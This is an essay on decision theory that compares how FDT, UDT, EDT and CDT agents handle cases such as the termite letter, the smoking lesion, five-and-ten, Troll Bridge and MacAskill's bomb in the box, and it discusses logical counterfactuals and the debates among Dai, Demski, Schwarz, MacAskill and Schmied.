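An agent who sets F(x) cuts the arrows into it, as Pearl's do-operator requires, so her beliefs about whatever shaped her algorithm stay the same. An agent who learns F(x) treats its value as information about mathematics, which Dai expresses as the statement "source code X outputs Y". The agent hasn't worked out whether this statement is true, so she assigns probabilities to it and to its combinations with other facts. To condition on it, she discards every combination in which it is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1.

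Setting an output and learning it give the same answer against an exact copy. Suppose she thinks the two players' code is equally likely to output "cooperate" for both or "defect" for both. If she learns that hers outputs "cooperate", she discards the second possibility and is certain that her copy cooperates. If she sets her output to "cooperate", the arrow from her output to her copy means that the copy cooperates too. The operations can differ when something upstream of her output also affects her prospects by another route, because learning the output gives her evidence about that upstream fact and setting it doesn't.

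Dai said he prefers conditioning because it seems simpler and more elegant, and because he knows of no compelling argument for using causal graphs. He accepted that his approach has unresolved problems and was glad for others to try the causal one. He also explained that UDT needs probabilities for mathematical statements because it replaces "I" with a description of the agent's source code. An agent who conditions on "I do this" needs a formal definition of "I", and Dai expected all kinds of problems from making it a basic term in her model.

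In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Soares describes the disagreement in much the same way. As he recalls it, Dai still wants an account in which reasoning about impossible outputs is just conditioning under logical uncertainty. Soares says he tried to make FDT's formalism general enough to allow this, although the paper emphasises graphs. He remembers the disagreement as one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

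Yudkowsky cuts the arrows so that, as with the exact copy, an agent can't infer that an option must be the best because she picked it. But cutting requires a graph, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. An agent who conditions on her output needs only her probabilities, as long as they don't misleadingly connect that output to everything else.

### The termite letter

The termite letter, also called XOR blackmail, looks at first like a good test of the two operations. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) In Arbital's version, the agent owns an apartment building, and termites would cost her $1,000,000. She receives a letter asking for $1,000 from a man known for his honesty and his skill at predicting what people will do. He assures her that either her building has termites or he predicted that she would send the money, but not both.

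Assume that he predicts perfectly and sends the letter whenever this statement is true. The prior probability of termites can be 0.4%, a figure that Soares and Fallenstein use in a similar case. Her two policies lead to these results:

| | Termites (0.4%) | No termites (99.6%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if she gets the letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | −$4,996 |
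| Refuses if she gets the letter | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | −$4,000 |

Her policy has no effect on the termites. By paying, she only ensures that the letter reaches her when her building is sound.

An EDT agent updates on the letter and then conditions on her act. She pays, because if she pays there are no termites and she loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. She also pays if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, since she then expects to lose about $1,041 by paying and $284,483 by refusing.

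A CDT agent also updates on the letter, but she holds the probability of termites fixed when she compares paying with refusing. Refusing therefore saves her $1,000 whatever that probability is.

An FDT agent sets F(letter), her output on reading the letter:

F(letter) → Prediction → Letter ← Termites → Damage

No arrow runs from F(letter) to Termites, so she keeps the probability of termites at 0.4% for both outputs, gets the averages in the table and refuses. She also has to recompute the letter, as the hitchhiker recomputes her arrival in town. If she cut the arrows but kept the letter as evidence, she would pay, because the letter is downstream of F(letter) and she would infer from the supposed payment that her building was sound. A TDT agent who follows Pearl's order also recomputes the letter and refuses, unless she was already certain that she would refuse. In that case the letter makes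 her certain that she has termites, and she is indifferent because neither output would help.

An updateless EDT agent refuses to pay without cutting any links in a graph. Before any letter arrives, her probability of termites is 0.4% whether she learns that her algorithm outputs "pay" or "refuse" on reading the letter, so she gets the same averages.

| | Updates on the letter | Uses the prior |
|---|---|---|
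| Learns her choice | Pays | Refuses |
| Sets her choice and recomputes what follows | Refuses | Refuses |

Only an agent that both updates on the letter and conditions on its own action pays. Garrabrant cites the letter as an easy case for separating updateful EDT from CDT. It works well for that, but it doesn't separate FDT from updateless EDT, because neither pays.

Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse, as an evidentialist can point out. But the refusers who get letters are just the few with termites. Someone who judges the hitchhiker's policy by counting the people left in the desert should also count the building owners who never get a letter, and refusing is the better policy once they are counted.

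Soares and Fallenstein use much larger sums. A trading program may face a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher demands $100 million under the same "exactly one" arrangement. An EDT agent in its place would lose $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an agent who refuses. Soares and Fallenstein chose the case partly because the tickle defence doesn't apply to it. An agent may notice that she is inclined to refuse, but the message depends on what she finally does, so her act is still evidence.

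*Operationalizing FDT* describes a variant that could separate setting an output from learning it. Very early in life, before she has heard of updatelessness, the agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether she dies, not even through someone's prediction. If she conditions on burning it, she infers that she will live, but if she cuts the arrows into her output, she infers nothing and keeps the $10.

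It is doubtful whether anyone could be in this position. Ordinarily, the agent learns the "exactly one" statement by reading a letter, but an agent who never updates on observations doesn't learn it that way. She would have to deduce it by pure reasoning, and according to the post, it is hard to see how she could unless burning the money did influence her death. The post also suggests that she might keep the $10 because she would have wanted to commit to that before she found the proof.

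### The smoking lesion

The traditional case against EDT is the smoking lesion. A lesion makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Yudkowsky's gum example has the same structure. Arbital instead uses a version in which toxoplasmosis makes people fonder of cats. A vet has confirmed that the cat in front of the agent is healthy, but people who pet cats are more likely to have the infection already.

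Suppose 20% of people who pet the cat are infected, compared with 10% of people who don't. Petting it is worth $10 to her, and being infected costs her $1,000. If she conditions on her act, petting is worth $10 − $200 = −$190 and leaving the cat alone is worth −$100, so she leaves it alone. If she sets her act or her output, the probability of infection is the same for both options, and petting is better by $10.

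According to the tickle defence, an EDT agent who has noticed how much she likes cats already has all the evidence her act could give her, so she pets the cat too. Demski accepts this and says that EDT and CDT agree about the smoking lesion. Arbital says the case is hard even to set up for agents who know their own algorithms, because they should already have taken those algorithms into account. And if they all reason alike and all pet the cat, the correlation between petting and infection disappears. Arbital restores it by adding EDT agents, who don't pet the cat. *Operationalizing FDT* takes no position on whether the case is possible or whether an EDT agent would smoke.

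In Dai's version of conditioning, the agent learns what certain source code outputs. If she can tell from the code whether the infection helped to shape it, the output gives her no further evidence of infection, and she pets the cat. If she can't tell, learning that the code outputs "pet" is evidence of infection, and she may leave the cat alone. Conditioning and cutting therefore lead to the same choice only when she understands herself well enough, which helps to explain the dispute.

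Demski applies similar reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor knows the agent's choice no better than she does, an EDT agent who plays repeatedly learns that the prediction gives her no further information once she knows her own choice, and she takes both boxes. If the predictor knows her choice better than she does, she takes only one box. Demski thinks that a CDT agent who learned about causes only from experiments might also take one box, because no experiment would show her that her choice doesn't affect the contents.

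More generally, Garrabrant thinks EDT and CDT can differ for updateless agents only if the agent has "weird non-Bayesian" beliefs, since a proper Bayesian always has the tickle defence. This doesn't settle the matter for him, because every real agent has such beliefs. He thinks EDT is right for an ideal reasoner, while CDT is uglier but better suited to an agent whose beliefs about herself are unreliable. Demski uses the name "Scott's Paradox", after Garrabrant's first name, for the idea that the correct theory for an ideal agent can be catastrophic for one who only pretends to be ideal.

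### Five dollars or ten

In Drescher's five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and nothing else depends on her choice. An agent who reasons by formal proof can still take the $5.

Suppose she knows her own program and reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe programs. She looks for proofs about what each bill would bring her. If she finds a proof that the $5 bill brings more, she takes it, and otherwise she takes the $10. Let S be this sentence:

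If she takes the $5 she gets $5, and if she takes the $10 she gets $0.

The second half looks false, but logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. If she doesn't take the $10, any claim about what she gets "if she takes the $10" is true. She can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. She finds it, and her program makes her take the $5.
2. She gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
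3. She doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

The last step uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Whenever PA proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S. PA can carry out the four steps above, so it proves S. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Her reasoning contains no logical error. Every "if" she relied on is true, and the second is true because she acted on it.

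An agent who sets her output avoids this problem because she never asks what she could deduce from a false premise. She sets her output to "take the $10", recomputes her payoff and gets $10.

An agent who conditions on her actions has a related difficulty. If she is certain that she will take the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, and she can't condition on it. Soares and Fallenstein add that giving it a tiny probability may not solve the problem. Suppose she would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits, and repairs cost $50. Conditional on taking the $10, she expects to lose $40, so she takes the $5. Her inference is correct, but it counts the repairs against taking the $10 even though taking it wouldn't cause the damage.

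A different search order prevents the false proof in some cases. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a version of UDT that looks for any action that provably leads to the best outcome, then tries the next best outcome if it finds none. Suppose PA could prove that an agent running this search never takes action a. PA would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false premise. The search would return a or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. If PA is sound, the search can't return a, so proofs that could mislead the search never arise when it evaluates itself.

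The same search can fail when it evaluates a different program. Soares and Fallenstein's example has three actions, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program never returns Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, it gets 3. If the search tries Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best action.

Another remedy is the "chicken rule". If the agent ever proves that she won't take an action, she takes it immediately. As long as her logic is consistent, she can then never prove this about any action, so she can't use such a proof to dismiss an option.

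### Troll Bridge step by step

The chicken rule leads to a new problem in *Troll Bridge*, a post presenting Sam Eisenstat's results. An agent can cross a bridge for a gain of 10 or stay for 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a loss of 10, if she crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the bad reason is that her logic, PA, is inconsistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so she would almost certainly be safe crossing.

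She looks for proofs of what each action brings and takes the action with the highest provable value. Let D be the sentence "if she crosses, she gets −10". She reasons in PA:

1. Suppose that D has a proof and that she crosses anyway.
2. Given her program, she would cross only if she had also proved that crossing brings 10 or 0.
3. PA would then have proved two different payoffs for something she actually does, so PA would be inconsistent.
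4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and she would get −10.
5. So if D has a proof, D is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

She finds this proof and doesn't cross. The post accepts that caution is reasonable for an agent who acts only on proofs, because PA, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. It objects that she becomes certain that crossing would lead to the explosion when she ought to be unsure. She also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

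A second version shows more clearly that she is making a mistake. The agent now uses probabilities and conditions on her action, so she follows EDT. She also follows the chicken rule, crossing if she gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if she crosses because of that rule. Suppose again that D has a proof. Her expected value for crossing is then −10, so she could cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So D is true if it has a proof, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

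She refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion. Suppose an explosion would cost her a millionth of a point and she had thought it 1% likely. By an ordinary calculation, crossing would be worth about 9.9 points, but she stays because she has proved, by her own reasoning, that an explosion is certain if she crosses.

One commenter finds the agent's reasoning sane, because if she crosses, she must have proved that crossing is safe. That requires proving that her own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. A reply in the discussion compares this to chess, where a player considering a move should first see where it leads, rather than assume that she would have to be mad to make it. That assumption may be the only reason the move looks mad. The reply is persuasive for chess, where the consequences of a move don't depend on the player's sanity. The consequences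 of crossing the bridge do depend on the agent's sanity, so the commenter has a point, but this doesn't justify the agent's certainty.

Another commenter objects that the argument depends on what the agent does when she finds no useful proof. The post answers that the troll can adapt his rule to whichever program she runs. If she sometimes crosses at random to learn, the troll can punish those crossings. Even an agent who has crossed safely many times may eventually find the proof and stop crossing.

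The post calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The possible inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would both make her cross the bridge and cause the harm. The tickle defence doesn't help because she can't inspect her own logic and confirm that it is consistent, so Troll Bridge is a good candidate for the kind of case Garrabrant had in mind.

### Letting a supposition disagree with a proof

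Demski claims that EDT fails at Troll Bridge and that "FDT variants will often succeed". His 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* explains how. Suppose the agent calculates the value of crossing by setting her output, without using what she has proved about crossing. She might then have a proof of D and still value crossing at 10. If she crossed, it would be because she valued it, so nobody could infer that her logic was inconsistent. The argument therefore fails at the second step, and Löb's theorem can't be applied.

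"Often" matters here because Arbital counts the proof-based method as a special case of FDT, and an agent who uses that method fails at the bridge just as an EDT agent does. An agent avoids this failure by supposing an output in a way that doesn't have to respect every proof about it, whether or not she calls her theory FDT.

Eisenstat once favoured giving an agent almost complete freedom in her suppositions. The main rule was that if she supposes something true, the outcome she infers must be the actual one. She could test a supposition by acting on it, but nobody could show her to be wrong about an act she never takes. She could reasonably take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

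Demski thinks this is too permissive. He argues that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against any agent who expects one thing from setting an action and another from learning that she took it. He thinks the two expectations should match in real situations, and that EDT is correct in that respect. Eisenstat came to agree.

To reconcile this with Troll Bridge, Demski proposes that the agent calculate the two expectations separately. At the bridge, both are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so no bookmaker can exploit her. If she imagines having proved D, the conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the value of setting her output to crossing stays at 10. She would therefore still cross, so the proof of D fails and the two expectations never differ in reality.

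This is an elegant solution, but Demski had no finished theory when he wrote the post. He needs rules strong enough to make the two expectations converge as the agent learns, but weak enough that a proof about crossing can't lower both. A troll could also punish anyone whose two expectations would differ. Demski replies that such a troll would be punishing everyone who doesn't follow EDT, so not crossing would be the obvious choice.

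### Attempts to define logical counterfactuals

Conditionals with impossible premises can be meaningful. On the standard philosophical account they are all true, because no possible world makes the premise true. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues against this with examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of logic is valid. It is true that if one could, another could decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but false that if one could, another could decide every truth of arithmetic. Both conditionals have the same impossible premise. Decision theorists need equally reliable rules for telling which conditionals about an agent's output are true.

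A method that uses graphs would also have to handle partial resemblance. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used for the exact copy, the agent should cooperate, because cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4. In the right graph, the opponent's act depends on both her algorithm and a random variable. This graph is easy to draw because the problem description supplies it, but a program that searched only for perfect copies of her algorithm would miss its connection to the opponent's act.

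The proof-based method doesn't need a graph, since any proof about the outcome has to include the effects of the agent's algorithm wherever it occurs. But the method requires a device that can determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. It also can't account for probabilities, because it looks for actions that provably lead to an outcome.

Skill at proving things can even put the agent at a disadvantage. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins their own number in dollars. Otherwise both win nothing. A person who has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors writes 9. The UDT agent playing against him proves that he will write 9, so it writes 1.

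Garrabrant informally conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* tests this with a choice much like Troll Bridge. One action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action yields 5. The post argues that the conjecture would classify an intuitively spurious consequence as real. Troll Bridge began as an objection to this proof-length approach.

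A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, which proof search does not do, and revises them as it finds proofs. Demski notes that a large but finite computer could run one. An agent could use it to condition on her output in Dai's way before she knew what the output was. However, an agent built on a logical inductor can cross the troll's bridge safely for a long time, then find the proof of D and stop crossing.

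An agent could also avoid impossible suppositions by imagining that she had different source code. Suppose she has played the five-and-ten problem many times and has always found $10 on the left and $5 on the right. Code that would still go right despite this history might be likely only in a very different world, perhaps one with $100 on the right. Imagining that she had such code could then lead her to imagine that world too, and to go right even though she has no reason to think she is in it.

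*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) tries to recover the arrows from probabilities. It proposes testing graphs of mathematical facts by the Markov condition, the rule about common causes that the two calculators illustrated. The agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks it against her probabilities and revises it until it fits them.

The test fails for facts she already knows, because a fact with probability 1 gives no information about anything else. The post suggests the same two remedies as for the hitchhiker's arrival, which are going back to earlier beliefs or comparing arguments. If she uses a logical inductor, she could go back to a step when the fact was still uncertain, but the post gives no rule for choosing the step. To compare arguments, she checks whether the shortest argument for both facts together is shorter than the two separate arguments combined. If it is, the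 facts share structure and she should link them.

The overlap between two arguments is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself show which fact depends on the other. A commenter adds that the overlap can reveal only facts that support each other, since a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. According to the post, somebody would still need to check whether the resulting graphs match intuitions about logical causes.

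Even when she has good probabilities, different graphs can fit them and still imply different results when she sets a variable. With only two linked facts, for example, an arrow in either direction fits equally well. The post expresses the hope that real graphs are rich enough to rule out the wrong arrows. Until someone shows this for mathematical facts, the agent's first intuitive guess may still determine which systems she treats as changing with her output.

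## The bomb in the box: accepting a known loss

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is a case where a predictor has simulated the agent and, he argues, the theory gives terrible advice. Simulation is the link FDT's defenders want, and the objection doesn't depend on who draws the graph or on whether two calculators run the same algorithm.

An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulated agent took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and left a note explaining that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent has a happy life. She is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever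 predict her again, so her choice can't earn her a useful reputation.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the bomb.

### The two calculations

Assume that the predictor was forecasting what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and that an agent who finds Left empty takes it for nothing. Let V be the loss, in dollars, from burning to death. Before anyone has made a prediction, the two policies are worth:

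Take Left on seeing a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × (−V)

Take Right on seeing a bomb: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × (−$100)

An agent that takes Left meets a bomb only when the predictor errs, while one that takes Right nearly always meets a bomb and pays $100 to avoid it. If V is the dollar cost of dying, the two policies tie when V is about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year. If dying costs $1,000,000, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the hitchhiker problem, the policy of taking Left costs an average of a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar.

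If the agent instead takes the bomb as given, she loses V by choosing Left and $100 by choosing Right. Right is then better for anyone who would pay more than $100 to avoid burning to death.

With V at $1,000,000, an FDT agent switches to Right once the predictor errs more than about once in 10,000 cases. The risk in MacAskill's case is far smaller than the risk people take when they drive across town to save $100. One commenter on the critique suspects that people judge such tiny chances of disaster badly, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, taking Left then costs $10 on average and taking Right costs $99. An FDT agent who sees the fine still takes Left and loses $1,000 when she could have lost $100. The fine is less horrifying than the bomb, but the objection remains because she still accepts a known loss for no gain in her actual situation.

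### What each agent supposes changed

The graph has the same shape as the hitchhiker's:

F(bomb) → Prediction → Bomb → Payoff

F(bomb) → Act → Payoff

A CDT agent sets Act and holds the bomb's location fixed. An EDT agent conditions on both the bomb and her act, so she infers from taking Left that the predictor made a mistake and that she is about to die. An FDT agent sets F(bomb) and doesn't condition on the bomb, so she gets the first calculation. A UDT1 agent gets the same figures from her world-programs. A UDT1.1 agent chooses the policy of taking Left whatever she sees.

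When the FDT agent supposes that her output is "Left", almost every situation she imagines contains no bomb, so in those situations she never takes a box with a bomb in it. Schwarz uses blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory* to make the same point, that FDT may rate an act by looking only at situations in which nobody performs it. An FDT agent therefore can't be asking what would happen if she performed the act, because she would perform it in any such situation. Schwarz concludes that she must be asking what would happen if FDT returned that output.

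TDT needs a separate test because the bomb, unlike Omega's coin, depends on the agent's decision. If she still conditions on the bomb after setting her output, she takes Right, just as she would refuse to pay the driver. If she follows Pearl's order and recomputes the bomb, the result depends on how sure she was of her own choice. With V at $1,000,000, her options are worth:

| Her earlier probability of taking Right | Probability that the predictor misread her, given the bomb | Value of Left | Value of Right |
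|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| 1% | about 10⁻²² | almost $0 | −$100 |
| 50% | 10⁻²⁴ | almost $0 | −$100 |
| 100% | 0% | $0 | −$100 |

The hitchhiker who was certain what she would do went on to do it, but here certainty leads the agent to do the opposite. An agent who was sure she would take Right trusts the predictor, reasons that there would have been no bomb if her output had been "Left", and takes Left. An agent who was sure she would take Left concludes that the predictor misread her, and takes Right. She switches from Right to Left once her earlier probability of taking Right rises above about one in 10²⁰, so any ordinary doubt about herself leads her to take the bomb.

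MacAskill's objection therefore applies to TDT as well as to FDT and UDT if TDT agents recompute what they have observed, even though they refuse to pay Omega. To avoid the bomb reliably, an agent has to hold fixed even observations that depend on her choice.

### What the simulated agent saw

A commenter on the critique points out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, and the predictor should have left the real box empty. The bomb's presence then means that the predictor made a mistake. In this version, no forecast depends on F(bomb), so a UDT agent takes Right.

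If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, a real agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Some defenders of FDT use this to argue that taking Left is sensible. Among agents who take Left, every simulated agent sees a bomb, but only one in 10²⁴ real agents does. An agent who sees a bomb and takes Left is therefore almost certainly in the simulation, where her choice saves the real agent $100 and burns nobody.

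The same commenter explains why a selfish person might still take Right. If she is simulated, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left kills her. Her concern for herself alone is an indexical preference, which UDT can't express. Another participant suggests that she could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies who have seen one. She would then take Right, but the first commenter replies that she would have replaced her selfish values with different and possibly stranger ones.

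The defence also assumes that the predictor has created somebody who could wonder whether she was real. A predictor might forecast the agent without creating such a person, unless any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious. Schwarz rejects a similar argument about blackmail. He says he is sure that he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

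### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. She doesn't need to average over possibilities, because there is only one. An agent who takes Left while certain that it contains a bomb violates this principle.

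Someone might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain about the world. MacAskill answers that she assigns probability 1 to whatever she counts as evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

Several commenters reply that agents who follow the principle can't keep promises when keeping them would leave the agents worse off. Under the principle, the hitchhiker refuses to pay once she is in town, and an agent who can see the million takes both transparent boxes. In another example, a suspect can confess, lie or decline to answer. When she is innocent, she does best by saying so. But if she declines to answer only when she is guilty, her silence reveals her guilt. To prevent this, she has to stay silent when innocent too, although she can see that doing so leaves her worse off.

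A commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a bet similar to counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor offers an agent two dollars if she wins a fair coin toss and asks for one if she loses, but he pays only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who pays when she loses gains an average of $0.50 per bet. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she keeps her dollar when she loses, so the predictor would not pay her when she wins.

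These examples show that the principle isn't neutral, because anyone who wants to pay the driver when there is no uncertainty left has already rejected it. But they don't refute it, because a causal theorist accepts that the selfish hitchhiker should refuse to pay. The bomb is most awkward for people who would pay the driver but wouldn't choose to burn. They can point out that the hitchhiker is alive because of her policy, while the agent at the boxes dies because of hers. That difference is important, but it doesn't appear in the formulas for FDT and UDT.

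### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and his objections don't rely on Guaranteed Payoffs. In his version of blackmail, the victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once, and Schwarz calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do much better. FDT agents do better only if we also count the threats they never receive. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might count those when deciding what kind of agent to build, but the engineer's choice would depend on the agent's environment. For example, someone might offer good options to CDT agents and only bad ones to FDT agents.

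Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma. Schwarz replies that the dispute is about what "depends" means. To a causal theorist, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the agent's winnings also depend on the contents of a box she can't influence.

Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with different values. With the payoffs used earlier, if a player in the prisoner's dilemma cares about her copy as much as herself, cooperating is better by 1 whatever the copy does. A proud agent who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Both would still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks people practically never face it. This is a sensible design, but it doesn't settle how someone with purely selfish values should choose.

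His most unusual example is called Procreation. A woman knows that having children would make her miserable, and has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0. If FDT had recommended against children, there would have been a 95% chance that she never existed. Under FDT, declining is therefore worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 10 for having children. She has children and is miserable, although she could have had the better life at no risk to her existence.

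A commenter objects that the agent's father must have reasoned the same way, and so must his father, back to a first ancestor whose existence didn't depend on anybody's choice. Schwarz answers that he never meant the connections between generations to be perfect. He sees no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. A defender could reply that the comparison leaves out FDT agents whose fathers declined to have children. But she would have to count never existing as a loss for someone, which is hard to justify.

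### Judging the act beforehand

In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski argues that the CDT and EDT agents are the ones who fail to maximise expected utility, when it is measured by the probabilities that define the problem. They nearly always pay $100 to avoid a negligible risk. He compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, then says that the bet looks irrational now.

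But the gambler has already lost, while the agent at the boxes can still take Right and live. She is more like a gambler who may withdraw her stake after seeing the dice. Demski could reply that the predictor would have foreseen the withdrawal and set worse terms. That is true, but the dispute is about whether this still matters once she has seen the dice.

Judging the theories by expected utility under the agent's prior also risks circularity, since a UDT agent chooses whatever scores highest by that measure. Demski still thinks the theories are not on an equal footing, because a CDT agent choosing a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over CDT, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. This argument avoids the circularity because it uses the CDT agent's own standard. But, as in Newcomb's problem, it supports only a change made before the prediction, not taking Left once the bomb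 is in front of her.

MacAskill objects that the prior is a poor measure anyway. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill thinks she would still choose avocado if she went by her prior. Demski correctly replies that she uses the prior to rate policies, and a policy can respond to what she has learned. Suppose she was 60% confident that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. By her prior, always choosing avocado is worth 0.6 and choosing whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 1, so she follows the second policy and chooses hummus.

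Demski also argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should describe how agents come to face it, which he calls the problem's "construction". MacAskill's case includes a failure rate, so its construction must include the occasions when the agent finds no bomb. We can draw it as a tree, as game theorists do for multi-stage games. The best plan from the start of the tree includes taking Left, but once the agent is on the branch with the bomb, her best move is to take Right. Game theorists often require a plan to be best from every later branch as well, and UDT drops this requirement. The tree makes Demski's standard precise without any impossible suppositions, but an agent who finds the bomb still needs a reason to judge her options from the start of the tree.

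### Right acts and good procedures

MacAskill suspects the two sides are answering different questions. A criterion of rightness determines which acts are right, while a decision procedure is a method people use to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. If FDT is a procedure for agents to follow and CDT is a criterion for judging acts, they needn't conflict.

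He doubts that FDT is the best procedure either. Nobody should adopt it in a world where people burn its followers at the stake, and no human brain could carry out its calculations all day. He prefers "global CDT", in which we assess acts, characters, rules and anything else by their effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act, although it may be right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

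Demski points out that we can also assess an algorithm's output on a given input. By global CDT's own method, the best output on seeing the bomb is "Left", because changing that output would also have changed the simulation. The right act and the best output then conflict, but the agent can take only one box. MacAskill answers that a rational disposition sometimes produces an irrational act.

This division of labour doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the act is rational even when it turns out badly given what the agent has observed. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) states that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about good dispositions or how to program an AI. A reply on LessWrong fairly calls this winning by definition, since a defender of FDT can agree that the subject is wise decisions and still disagree about which decisions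 are wise.

### Commitment theory

The July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, by Elias Schmied, takes the separation further. It generalises the familiar advice to bind oneself in advance into a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory then covers which choices are rational, while commitment theory covers how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

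In Schmied's version of the bomb case, the right-hand box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. His imagined agent weeps, reaches for the glitter bomb, and finally takes the real bomb because she can't betray her past self. Schmied says that whether a real person could go this far is an empirical question.

For a CDT agent, a commitment is useful only if it comes before the prediction, and MacAskill's predictor is long dead. If the predictor ran her simulation before the agent committed to Left, the commitment can only get the agent killed. LessWrong writers call an agent whose commitments have this limit "Son-of-CDT". Schmied replies that nobody has been predicting human beings closely enough for the difference to matter. That is plausible for real people, but the predictor in the thought experiment may have predicted the agent that closely. To get Left in every version,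 the great commitment has to include promises that the agent never made but would have benefited from making, and CDT's approval of binding oneself in advance doesn't cover those.

Dai objects to giving up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a more elegant theory, in which people should always do what is rational. Schmied answers that rationality could have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. He also says that he offers this framing mainly to make conversation easier and doesn't think it ultimately works. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full theory needs metaphysical claims and defends them.

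One reader asks whether he has just committed himself to demanding $9 in every $10 ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. That commitment would work well against someone who accepts any offer, but badly against someone who has committed to refusing less than half. The great commitment doesn't specify which opponent to assume.

Uncertainty about decision theory gives the agent a good practical reason to take Right, though it doesn't settle whether she should judge her choice by the prior or by what she sees. Suppose V is $1,000,000 and she can compare the two standards in dollars. If the prior is the correct standard, Left saves her $100. If she should go by what she sees, Left costs her $999,900 more than Right. She should then take Left only if she is more than 99.99% confident that the prior is the correct standard, and few people could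 honestly claim that much confidence in a disputed theory.

### What she would be setting

An intervention on the agent's algorithm means something different on each of these readings:

| Reading | What she supposes different | What she does at the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| FDT identifies the rational act | What her function returns on seeing a bomb, wherever somebody computes or predicts it | Takes Left, as the rational choice |
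| FDT is a good procedure | The program or character she had before the prediction | Takes Left if she has that character, although Right is the right act |
| FDT describes a good commitment | A promise by her earlier self | Takes Left out of loyalty |

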